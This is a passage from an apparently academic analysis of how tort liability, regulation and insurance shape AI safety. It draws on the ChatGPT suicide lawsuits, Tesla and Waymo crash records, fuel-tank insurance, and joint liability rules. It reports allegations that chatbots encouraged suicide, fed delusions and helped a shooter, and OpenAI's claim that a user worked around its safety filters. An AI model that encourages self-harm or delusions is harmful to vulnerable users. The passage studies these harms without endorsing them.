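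OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT, broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters. OpenAI said ChatGPT had pointed Raine to sources of support more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI also gave the court the full chat transcripts under seal and said the complaint had quoted them selectively.

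The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Carrier Management (2025) reports. The 100 referrals are evidence that a safeguard was working, but a jury could also conclude from them that the danger was obvious and that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to end the conversations.

Blaming the user can weaken a developer's incentive to add safeguards even when the developer loses in court. Courtemanche and Garuccio explain that in states with pure comparative negligence, a court reduces an award by the injured person's share of the fault. For example, a safeguard might cost $40,000 a year and prevent $50,000 a year in expected damages. If the developer expects a jury to put 60% of the fault on the user, the safeguard would save the developer only $20,000 a year, so the developer does not add it.

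Users who hide their intentions or break the rules may need protection most. A defence based on the terms of use rewards a developer for writing a ban, whether or not the ban changes anyone's behaviour.

OpenAI uses a different argument when a user harms somebody else. A woman has sued it over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept this, injured bystanders will find it harder to sue than users will.

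None of these arguments has yet led to a final ruling in *Raine*. A San Francisco judge grouped the case with 12 others at the end of January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The court was still organising the lawsuits in August, when Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers for the claimants, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

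Another case, in federal court, concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, and in April the judge refused to pause it while the state cases continue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

In October the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib and two by adults who say ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. The group expects the new lawsuits to join the coordinated cases.

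### What the companies changed

Character.AI and OpenAI both added safeguards after the lawsuits began, but they were under several kinds of pressure at once.

| Date | Pressure on the company | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces pop-up messages that direct users to a suicide helpline |
| December 2024 | More families sue, and the Texas attorney general opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and tools for parents |
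| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI, with wide press coverage | OpenAI publishes a list of planned improvements the same day |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies about chatbots and children, and bereaved parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI introduces parental controls and alerts about teenagers in distress |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots, and senators propose banning them for minors | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |

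The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, especially for the earliest changes. But OpenAI must already have been considering some of its improvements, since it published them on the day the Raines sued. When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors, a year into Garcia's lawsuit, it cited news reports and questions from regulators.

Publicity can change products without a lawsuit. In another study, Galasso and Luo found that manufacturers developed more technology to limit radiation doses after news reports in late 2009 that CT scanners had overexposed patients. A lawsuit over a child's death also brings publicity, so even a company that expects to win may add safeguards to reassure parents.

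An April 2026 court order gives clearer evidence of what a lawsuit can do. A woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her and that it fed his delusions about her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing on 6 May. OpenAI had already suspended the account, but the order prevented the company from restoring it before then. The lawsuit secured this precaution through a direct order, not through the prospect of damages.

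Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may consider similar claims at once. The states allege that OpenAI described its products as safe and trustworthy while ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide.

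These claims depend heavily on what OpenAI told the public, so OpenAI could reduce its legal risk by making ChatGPT safer or by promising less. The complaints also cite warnings from whistleblowers and other internal critics as evidence that OpenAI knew of the dangers. Using warnings this way may make a company take them more seriously, but it may also discourage staff from writing them down, much as petrochemical plants avoided training contract workers.

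The new safeguards have been announced far more often than they have been shown to reduce harm. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its experts had found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. This is a substantial improvement in the model's behavior, but OpenAI chose the test, and the result does not show how many people came to less harm. The two models also differed in many other ways.

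OpenAI estimated at the same time that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. Even a small change in how often ChatGPT responds badly could therefore affect many people.

National death statistics are unlikely to show whether a chatbot safeguard has reduced teenage suicides. Roughly 2,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year. If chatbots contributed to 1% of those deaths and a safeguard prevented all of them, the annual total would fall by 20. Chance alone can easily change the total by 45 from one year to the next.

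A better study would look at conversations and at what happened to users afterwards. OpenAI could add a new safeguard to randomly chosen groups of accounts at different times, and independent clinicians could grade a sample of answers without knowing which accounts had it. With users' consent, researchers could also count emergency hospital visits. This would show whether the safeguard works. Researchers would need internal documents showing when and why the company began the work to find out whether a lawsuit prompted the safeguard. The coordinated cases may reveal some of those documents.

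### Cars with and without a driver to blame

Companies sell car automation under two very different arrangements. A robotaxi company such as Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat, so it cannot say that a driver should have corrected the software's mistake. Tesla sells driver assistance called Autopilot and tells customers to supervise it at all times, so after a crash it can argue that the driver was not paying attention.

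This defence has often worked. Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot in California in 2023. But in August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, that killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend. The driver had been using Autopilot and was reaching for a phone he had dropped.

The jury set compensation at $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. The driver's fault reduced what Tesla owed in compensation by about $86 million, but the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company, more than twice that reduction. The total against Tesla was about $243 million, and the company said it would appeal.

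The regulator had acted before that verdict. In December 2023, after a long federal investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. Four months later the regulator opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked, partly because cars with the update were still crashing.

Waymo's safety record is much better documented. Its researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles, its driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to have in the same areas. The data are too limited to compare deaths, because at the American average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, fewer than one would be expected over that distance.

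Waymo bears more liability than Tesla, but it also uses more sensors and operates in areas it has mapped in detail, so its record may not be due to liability. Tesla's published figures compare driving with Autopilot, much of it on motorways, with all driving in the United States. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so these figures cannot show which liability arrangement is safer.

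Robotaxi companies can also lose their permits. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024. Any claim from the injured pedestrian was small compared with the loss of the business.

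To isolate the effect of liability, researchers would have to compare similar cars on similar roads after a change in who pays for crashes. Mercedes-Benz has come close to creating such a case. It accepts responsibility while its Drive Pilot system drives in certain slow motorway traffic. The same car also has ordinary driver assistance, which the driver must supervise. Researchers could compare crashes per mile under the two systems in the same traffic, but a difference might reflect the extra sensors that Drive Pilot needs or the choices of drivers who turn it on.

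Comparing states, the method that worked in medicine, will be harder with AI. A Texas cap on damages mainly affects doctors in Texas, so researchers can compare them with doctors elsewhere. But a carmaker or chatbot developer usually sends the same software to every state. If Texas made developers liable for more accidents, a developer might improve its product nationwide, and a comparison between Texas and other states would show no effect even though the law had worked. Researchers would do better to compare companies by how much of their business is in Texas and check whether those with the most customers there improved their software first.

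## Whether insurance lowers harm or weakens care

Insurance gives victims money that a small company may not have, but it can also create moral hazard and so weaken a company's response to a new liability rule. The outcome depends mostly on what the insurer knows about its customers and how it uses that knowledge.

### How insurance changes the incentive to take care

The medicines chatbot has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million of harm, and $40,000 of training halves that chance. An uninsured developer that can pay its damages saves an average of $100,000 a year in damages by doing the training. Insurance can remove that saving or leave it intact.

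| Insurance | Developer's yearly saving from training | Does it pay $40,000 for the training? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | Yes |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | $0 | No |
| Fixed premium, developer pays the first $2 million of a loss | $10,000 | No |
| Fixed premium, developer pays the first $10 million of a loss | $50,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, premium falls by a quarter of the reduction in risk | $25,000 | No |
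| Full cover, premium falls by the whole reduction in risk | $100,000 | Yes |

A *deductible* is the part of a loss that the customer pays first. Here, the developer does the training only if the deductible is at least $8 million, and a company with $1 million could never pay that much. A premium based on risk works better for small companies, because reducing risk lowers their premium every year, whether or not an accident happens.

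The insurer can offer that reward only if it knows whether the developer did the training. It can inspect the developer's work, but a $70,000 inspection would waste money because the training saves only $60,000 more than it costs. The insurer can instead make the training a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the developer skipped it. This is cheaper than inspecting every customer, but if the developer has little money of its own, the refusal mostly hurts the victims.

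Insurance can also make a company more careful. The start-up with $1 million does no training when uninsured, because it expects to lose only $10,000 a year. If it had to carry $20 million of cover at a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout, training would cut the premium from $200,000 to $100,000, so it would pay for the training. It won't buy such expensive cover by choice, so a customer, a lender or a law would have to require it.

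### Trout's test for when insurance reduces harm

Trout proposes a two-step test, asking first which failures insurance could correct, such as companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause, and then whether insurers can observe and change what their customers do. Insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates.

Trout lists several failures, including lack of money and overconfidence. A founder who thinks a serious accident is nearly impossible will ignore the threat of damages but still has to pay a high premium. Insurers could also fund research that no single developer would pay for. For example, an insurer that covers five developers has a reason to fund a $10 million method for detecting deception that saves each of them $4 million, provided it does not have to pass the whole saving on in lower premiums.

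Trout thinks insurance has the greatest potential to reduce harm from catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Trout sees much less potential in small risks and in accidents that hurt a product's own customers, because customers already give companies a reason to avoid those.

Whether insurers achieve any of this depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the market. An insurer can learn little from past claims if accidents are rare or the technology keeps changing. If it insists on strict inspections, its customers may move to a rival that asks fewer questions. Trout therefore concludes that insurance could do a lot to make advanced AI safer but probably won't without government help. Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer that its customers own), which would cover a few large developers against catastrophes under a legal requirement to insure.

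Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI systems and would benefit from greater demand. According to the paper, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research, and AIUC did not fund it. The test is still useful because researchers can check each step against other industries.

### Fuel tanks and private insurance

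The best evidence that insurers can prevent accidents comes from underground fuel tanks, most of them at petrol stations. Old steel tanks corrode, and the leaking fuel can contaminate drinking water. In the late 1980s US regulators began requiring owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide this cover at a price that did not depend on how risky an owner's tanks were.

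By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund, so tank owners there turned to private insurers, which charged less for safer tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used 14 years of data on individual sites to compare Michigan with surrounding states that kept their funds.

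After the change, the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% in Michigan relative to the other states. Yin and colleagues estimate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years. At about $125,000 per cleanup, the saving was roughly $400 million. Owners had closed or replaced tanks that were likely to leak, because doing so now saved them money.

In studies of insurance, it is often hard to separate moral hazard from *adverse selection*, the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most cover. That was not a serious problem here, because every owner needed cover and the subsidised state fund was the better deal wherever it existed. Private customers had a new reason to hide small leaks, which could raise their premiums, but an owner who failed to report a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day.

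The result depends on a policy change in a single state. It also compares insurance that rewards care to insurance that does not, so it is better evidence for risk-based prices than for insurance in general. A related paper, *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?*, explains that insurance may still be better than the alternatives for such businesses, because small owners can escape a fine by going bankrupt and regulators lack the staff to check that every owner follows safety rules.

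### Car insurance and road deaths

Studies have found that car insurance can make people less careful. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Twenty-two states required drivers to have insurance by 1975, and 45 did by 1997.

Cohen and Dehejia found that road deaths rose when a new law reduced the share of uninsured drivers. They studied the change in law because drivers who choose to buy insurance may differ from those who do not, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. The rise is striking because drivers also risk their own lives, which might have been reason enough to drive carefully.

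They also studied no-fault laws, under which a driver's own insurer pays for injuries and the driver loses some of the right to sue whoever caused the crash. These laws increased traffic deaths by about 6%, or 60 a year in a state that would otherwise have 1,000. That supports the view that liability encourages care. Earlier studies had found more deaths, fewer deaths or no clear change, but they had not separated the effect of no-fault laws from that of compulsory insurance, which most of these states introduced at the same time.

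The estimate for insurance relies on the assumption that compulsory insurance laws affected deaths only by getting more drivers insured, so it would be wrong if states changed other road rules at the same time. *On the Road Again*, which covers US states from 1982 to 2006, found that death rates were higher where the law required drivers to carry more cover. This is consistent with moral hazard, but it is only an association.

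The findings on cars and tanks are compatible. An insurer can check a tank's material and age once, but in the years studied it could not see how fast a customer drove on each trip. The car studies also compare insurance with less insurance or none, while the tank study compares two ways of pricing it.

An insurer can assess some AI risks before it sets a premium, but others depend on what developers and deployers do afterward. It can examine how a developer trained and tested a model, much as it can inspect a tank. But the developer may update the model a week later, and a deployer may stop checking the model's answers when it is busy.

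### Why cyber insurers had little effect on security

Insurance against hacking and data theft is the closest precedent for AI insurance, and its results have been disappointing. Schwarcz and Wolff attribute much of the problem to poor data. State laws required companies to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, so companies kept those quiet. Insurers at first covered little except data breaches. When they expanded their coverage, criminals changed their methods, and a surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums.

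Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They mostly relied on long questionnaires, which often missed technical details such as how a company sets up its encryption. More thorough checks risked annoying customers and brokers, who could go elsewhere. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry. If two companies with the same revenue pay the same premium, the one that spends $40,000 on better security gets no discount for it.

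After a cyberattack, the insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. The lawyers sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, because that information could help someone suing the company. The insurer would need the same information to work out which safeguards prevent attacks. Many insurers require measures such as firewalls and multi-factor authentication (a second check when someone logs in), but they often lack good evidence on which are most effective.

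Schwarcz and Wolff describe how the market worked but do not compare attacks on insured and uninsured companies. Their account is good evidence that insurers did little to reward security, but it does not show that insurance made security worse. Allen summarises another criticism from their longer study, that insurers routinely reimbursed ransom payments and so arguably helped finance more attacks.

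Insurers may find AI even harder to assess. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market about AI. Allen quotes the association's admission that the answers mostly reflected "views and opinions rather than data". Data from past claims will also go out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for AI insurance with Trout as its lead author, notes that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months.

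*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers set prices partly by testing AI systems themselves, much as security firms test a network by trying to break into it. This should work well for common errors but is less reliable for rare ones. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 questions, a test of 10,000 questions has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. The insurer would need about 300,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer, and somebody would have to judge whether each answer was safe.

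### Safety measures that insurers helped to spread

Insurers have done better in some other fields. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and it went on to write safety standards for electrical products. Allen gives two more examples. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and American states and cities have since adopted many of its model codes as law. Car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash tests have influenced how manufacturers design cars.

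The Closed Claims Project used the kind of records that cyber insurers lacked. Anaesthetists read insurers' files on finished malpractice cases and looked for common causes. Many patients had been harmed because they could not breathe properly, a problem that better monitoring could often have caught in time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits the project with helping to reduce deaths sharply while making insurance more widely available.

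These histories have no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Better monitors were becoming available during the same period, and the anaesthetists' own profession ran the project. Still, in each success, insurers or researchers pooled what they knew, identified a specific precaution and got a whole industry to use it, so a company could not avoid it by changing insurer.

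### AI exclusions in ordinary policies

Insurers are starting to remove the "silent" cover for AI accidents that businesses have under policies that do not mention AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released three optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026.

| Form | Type of cover | Harm it excludes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
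| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes wrongs such as defamation. The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. That definition clearly includes the medicines chatbot.

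CG 40 47 removes any cover the pharmacy's general liability policy would otherwise have provided for the cyclist's injuries, while CG 40 48 leaves that cover in place. Neither exclusion applies if a human pharmacist gives the same wrong answer. The pharmacy might therefore prefer the pharmacist even if the chatbot makes fewer mistakes.

Some insurers have gone further. W.R. Berkley's exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional errors bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. By July 2026, Verisk was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

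It is unclear how many businesses have lost cover. Allen cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. That figure is a share of requests, not policies, and insurers with approval don't have to use the exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained approval but said it had no current plans to use it. In July a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

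Later reports suggest that exclusions have started to appear in actual policies. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force. The United States has millions of businesses, so this would be a very small share unless the records come from a sample. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurer Testudo, had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's exclusions immediately, but his company sells cover to businesses that lose theirs.

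Unclear insurance wording also causes problems. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that policies that do not mention AI could lead to disputes over claims. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, quotes John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, as saying that a broad exclusion could also create "real confusion and uncertainty". A pharmacy that does not know whether it is covered cannot sensibly decide how much to spend on preventing accidents.

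### Specialist policies and the AIUC-1 standard

A few insurers now sell cover written specifically for AI. They differ a good deal in how closely they look at what they insure.

Munich Re, which has sold AI insurance since 2018, agrees with each customer on a target for accuracy or errors, and pays if the system misses it. To set a sensible price, it has to learn how well the system works, and a more accurate system should cost less to insure. Testudo covers financial losses and injuries caused by AI output, but promised to do so without "invasive, time-consuming audits". That makes its policy easier to buy, but it is hard to reward customers for precautions without checking that they took them. Testudo also planned not to insure companies that develop or modify AI models, so it would have no direct influence over the people who could retrain the models.

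AIUC, Trout's employer, insures customers for up to $50 million and has written its own safety standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Auditors check a company's controls, and testers try to make its agents fail. If certification lowers what a company pays for insurance, the company has a reason to adopt the controls.

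AIUC has mixed incentives, because a lax standard would lead to more claims while a strict one might put customers off. Certification is evidence that an agent passed certain tests. To learn whether certified agents cause less harm, researchers would have to compare claims from similar companies with and without certificates.

Insurers could also monitor an agent while it works. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose scoring each action an agent takes by how hard it would be to undo, how much damage it could do and how uncertain the result is. A person would review the action when the expected saving is greater than the cost of the review. For example, if a change to a customer's records has a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, the expected loss is $2,000, so a $50 review that would prevent the loss is worth it.

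In a test by Xu and colleagues on 1,000 real records of AI agents writing software, reviewing the riskiest actions cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. In a separate simulation, using the same kind of information to set premiums cut the average pricing error from about $17,700 to $569. The losses were calculated with formulas because insurers do not yet have a history of settled claims involving AI agents, so the real savings could be very different.

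A customer who expects a lower premium for doing so may choose a safer agent or limit its permissions before it starts work, just as tank owners in Michigan replaced old tanks before they leaked. Xu and colleagues' argument that accurate premiums only transfer losses, while reviews prevent them, holds once the agent is at work.

### Cover for the largest developers

Specialist policies of $25 million to $50 million would pay the $20 million chatbot award, but they are tiny compared with what a leading AI developer might owe. Allen cites an October 2025 report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Allen notes that a single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for better-understood risks such as property damage.

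Anthropic warns in its October 2026 prospectus that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). According to EconoTimes, the company also says in the filing that insurers may lack the expertise and capacity to cover a severe one. The warning suggests that Anthropic does not expect an insurer to pay for a disaster, but it is not an estimate of how likely one is, because companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

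Covering only a small share of the damage from the largest disasters limits moral hazard, because the developer still bears most of the loss, up to the value of the company. But it also gives the insurer little reason to pay for expensive inspections to prevent those disasters. An insurer that covers $300 million of a $20 billion disaster bears only 1.5% of the damage.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive doesn't create much moral hazard, because the group still bears the loss unless it buys cover elsewhere. But it brings in no outsider with money at stake who might insist on more testing.

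Insurers have good reason to limit their cover, because one faulty model could affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 start-ups, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing $20 million of harm. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $200 million, and will rarely see more than 20. If the same flaw causes all the accidents, each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $20 billion. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

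*Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at the companies that supply AI models. This would protect insurers but leave a start-up that uses their models without cover for the faults it is least able to fix. The start-up usually cannot recover the loss from the supplier either, because their contract caps what the supplier owes. The exclusion would improve safety only if victims could claim directly against the supplier.

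### What companies do when they lose cover

An exclusion returns the risk to the company that bought the policy. That company might become more careful, stop using AI or keep using it without insurance. Under the table's assumptions, each company can pay the developer $40,000 for each round of chatbot training, and each round halves the risk.

| Company | Yearly earnings from the chatbot before safety and accident costs | Response to the exclusion | Expected yearly harm from the chatbot |
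|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy with $20 million | $300,000 | Pays for two rounds of training | $50,000 |
| Pharmacy with $20 million | $100,000 | Stops using the chatbot | $0 |
| Start-up with $1 million | $100,000 | Carries on without insurance or training | $200,000 |

The less profitable pharmacy withdraws because training and expected damages would together cost it at least $130,000. This prevents accidents, but customers lose any correct warnings the chatbot would have given them. The start-up carries on because bankruptcy limits its expected loss to $10,000 a year.

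Allen argues that for many American businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. This is plausible for a supplier whose customers demand proof of insurance, but less so for a start-up that sells a chatbot directly to the public, because its users are unlikely to ask. Insurance exclusions could therefore drive out cautious, solvent companies and leave more of the market to companies that cannot pay for accidents.

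Some companies won't respond at all because they don't know their cover has changed. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warned insurance brokers in November that most of their clients had not checked. These companies will behave as if they were still insured until somebody makes a claim.

### What claims data would need to record

Insurers' claims records alone cannot show which response is most common. Once an insurer excludes AI, its AI claims should fall towards zero whether companies become safer, stop using AI or leave their victims unpaid. Researchers would also need to know how much each company uses AI, what precautions it takes and how many people its systems harm, including those who are never compensated.

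| Response to the exclusion | AI use | Precautions | Harm per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| More care | Little change | Increase | Falls |
| Withdrawal | Falls | Little change among companies that remain | Depends on which companies leave |
| Uninsured operation | Little change | Little change | Little change, but more victims go unpaid |

Researchers could use renewal dates to compare similar companies with and without cover. If an insurer introduces an exclusion in January, customers whose policies renew that month lose cover then, while those who renew in July keep it for another six months. The comparison would be fairest if the insurer applied the exclusion to every customer at renewal, because excluding only the riskiest ones would make exclusions look more harmful than they are.

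To judge specialist policies, researchers would need to know each customer's risk before it bought cover. Otherwise, many claims might mean only that riskier companies were more eager to buy. Each claim record should include what the AI system did, which safeguards were working, the size of the loss, the deductible, and whether the premium had fallen after the customer improved its system.

Serious accidents may be too rare for a small study to detect a change in their rate. If 1% of companies have one each year, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 companies in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that better precautions had halved the rate. They could learn more quickly by also counting minor errors, such as wrong answers that a pharmacist caught before a customer saw them.

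*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers could require a technical report on the cause of a loss before settling a major claim. Such reports would supply much of the missing information, but companies may resist if victims' lawyers can obtain them. This is partly why cyber insurers' records are incomplete.

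## Rules that divide liability and limit what contracts can shift

When an insurer stops covering a start-up's AI product, a person injured by the product may win a lawsuit and still collect very little from the start-up. Whether another company must pay the rest depends on how the law divides the award. That company may then try to pass the cost on by contract, which works only if a court will enforce the terms.

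### One award and several defendants

In a 1992 survey of large US counties, 68% of lawsuits over products had more than one defendant. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) cites this figure as a reason to study how courts divide awards.

Under *proportionate liability*, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, one defendant may have to pay the whole award and can then try to recover the others' shares from them. The law can also place the whole loss on one party, as nuclear law does with a power plant's operator.

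Suppose a court awards the cyclist $20 million in the case over the medicines chatbot. It assigns 30% of the fault to the developer, 60% to the start-up that sold the chatbot and 10% to the driver who took both drugs. The start-up owes $12 million but goes bankrupt after paying $1 million, leaving $11 million of its share unpaid. The developer and the driver's insurer can both pay.

| Rule | Developer pays | Start-up pays | Driver pays | Cyclist goes without | Developer's yearly saving from training |
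|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | $6 million | $1 million | $2 million | $11 million | $30,000 |
| Joint and several, developer covers the missing share | $17 million | $1 million | $2 million | $0 | $85,000 |
| Joint and several, others divide the missing share by fault | $14.25 million | $1 million | $4.75 million | $0 | $71,250 |
| All on the developer | $20 million | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
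| All on the start-up | $0 | $1 million | $0 | $19 million | $0 |

If one defendant cannot pay, the cyclist loses that share of the compensation under proportionate liability, while the other defendants must cover it under joint and several liability. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, a California court divided a bankrupt defendant's share between the other two defendants according to their fault. It treated the bankrupt defendant as if it had never taken part, so the other two defendants' shares rose from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%.

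The last column again concerns the $40,000 of training that halves the risk, assuming that a court cannot observe the training and so leaves the shares of fault the same. The developer then pays for the training under joint and several liability, but under proportionate liability it does so only if its share of the fault is at least 40%. If the court could see the training and would clear a developer that had done it, the developer would pay for it under proportionate liability too, because the training would save it its whole expected payment of $60,000.

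American states have mostly moved away from full joint and several liability. *Does Tort Reform Matter in Environmental Outcomes?* (Marchand, 2016) cites a 2016 survey which found that 8 states still had the full rule, 14 used proportionate liability and 28 had a mixture. Many of the mixed rules make a defendant jointly liable only if it bears at least 50 or 51% of the fault. The developer in this example would fall below that threshold and owe $6 million.

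### Why ending joint liability can make some people more careful

If the cyclist can collect everything from the developer, the start-up may never have to pay. Proportionate liability removes that protection and gives the developer a reason to collect evidence against the start-up, because every percentage point of fault it shifts to others saves it $200,000. Under joint and several liability, proving that a bankrupt company was to blame saves the developer nothing. Carvell and colleagues argue that even people with no money may take more care if they expect a wealthier defendant to bring them into court, since a lawsuit would take up their time and cause them trouble.

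Whether care increases overall depends on how the two companies' precautions work together. Let *H<sub>a</sub>* be the expected harm when only the developer is careless, *H<sub>b</sub>* when only the deployer is, and *H<sub>ab</sub>* when both are. In Carvell and colleagues' model, both companies take the right amount of care if, when both are careless, each pays for the harm that its own carelessness added. The developer then pays *H<sub>ab</sub> − H<sub>b</sub>* and the deployer pays *H<sub>ab</sub> − H<sub>a</sub>*.

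| Type of accident | *H<sub>a</sub>* | *H<sub>b</sub>* | *H<sub>ab</sub>* | What each should pay | What each pays if they split the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either company alone could prevent it | $0 | $0 | $20 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Each company causes separate harm | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Either company alone can cause all of it | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $0 | $10 million |

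Either retraining the chatbot or having a pharmacist review its answers might alone prevent the cyclist's injury. Splitting the award then gives both companies too little reason to act, since each can hope the other will. But if a security failure at either company would expose the same patient records, splitting the award leads them to take more care than is worth its cost. The split produces the right amount of care only when each company causes separate harm.

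Courts could hardly use the ideal payments, which total $40 million when either company could have prevented the accident and zero when either could have caused it alone. Under joint and several liability, the company with money takes a great deal of care in all three cases, while the other takes too little. Carvell and colleagues add that if wealthy organisations prevent accidents most efficiently, ending the rule should lead to more accidents. An AI developer is likely to be such an organisation when the fault is in the model.

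### Births, accidental deaths and chemical releases

*First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) used US birth certificates from 1989 to 2001 to measure what happened after states restricted joint and several liability. Under joint and several liability, a hospital might have to pay for a doctor's mistakes because it usually has more money. After states limited full liability to defendants with at least half the fault, caesarean sections fell by about 7% and preventable complications by 13%. The rate of complications that doctors cannot prevent, such as a baby lying feet first, did not change, which suggests that doctors' behaviour explains the fall.

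Newborns' health scores did not change either, so the clearest benefit was to mothers. Marchand suggests that caesareans may have fallen instead because doctors were less afraid of lawsuits. That could explain fewer operations, but Currie and MacLeod also found fewer preventable complications among women who did not have a caesarean.

Results from other studies of medicine differ. *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?* (Yang, Studdert and Subramanian, 2012) found no link between tort reforms and bad birth outcomes. A review, *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, describes a study by Iizuka that used hospital records from 1994 to 2007 and found that preventable complications fell after states restricted joint liability.

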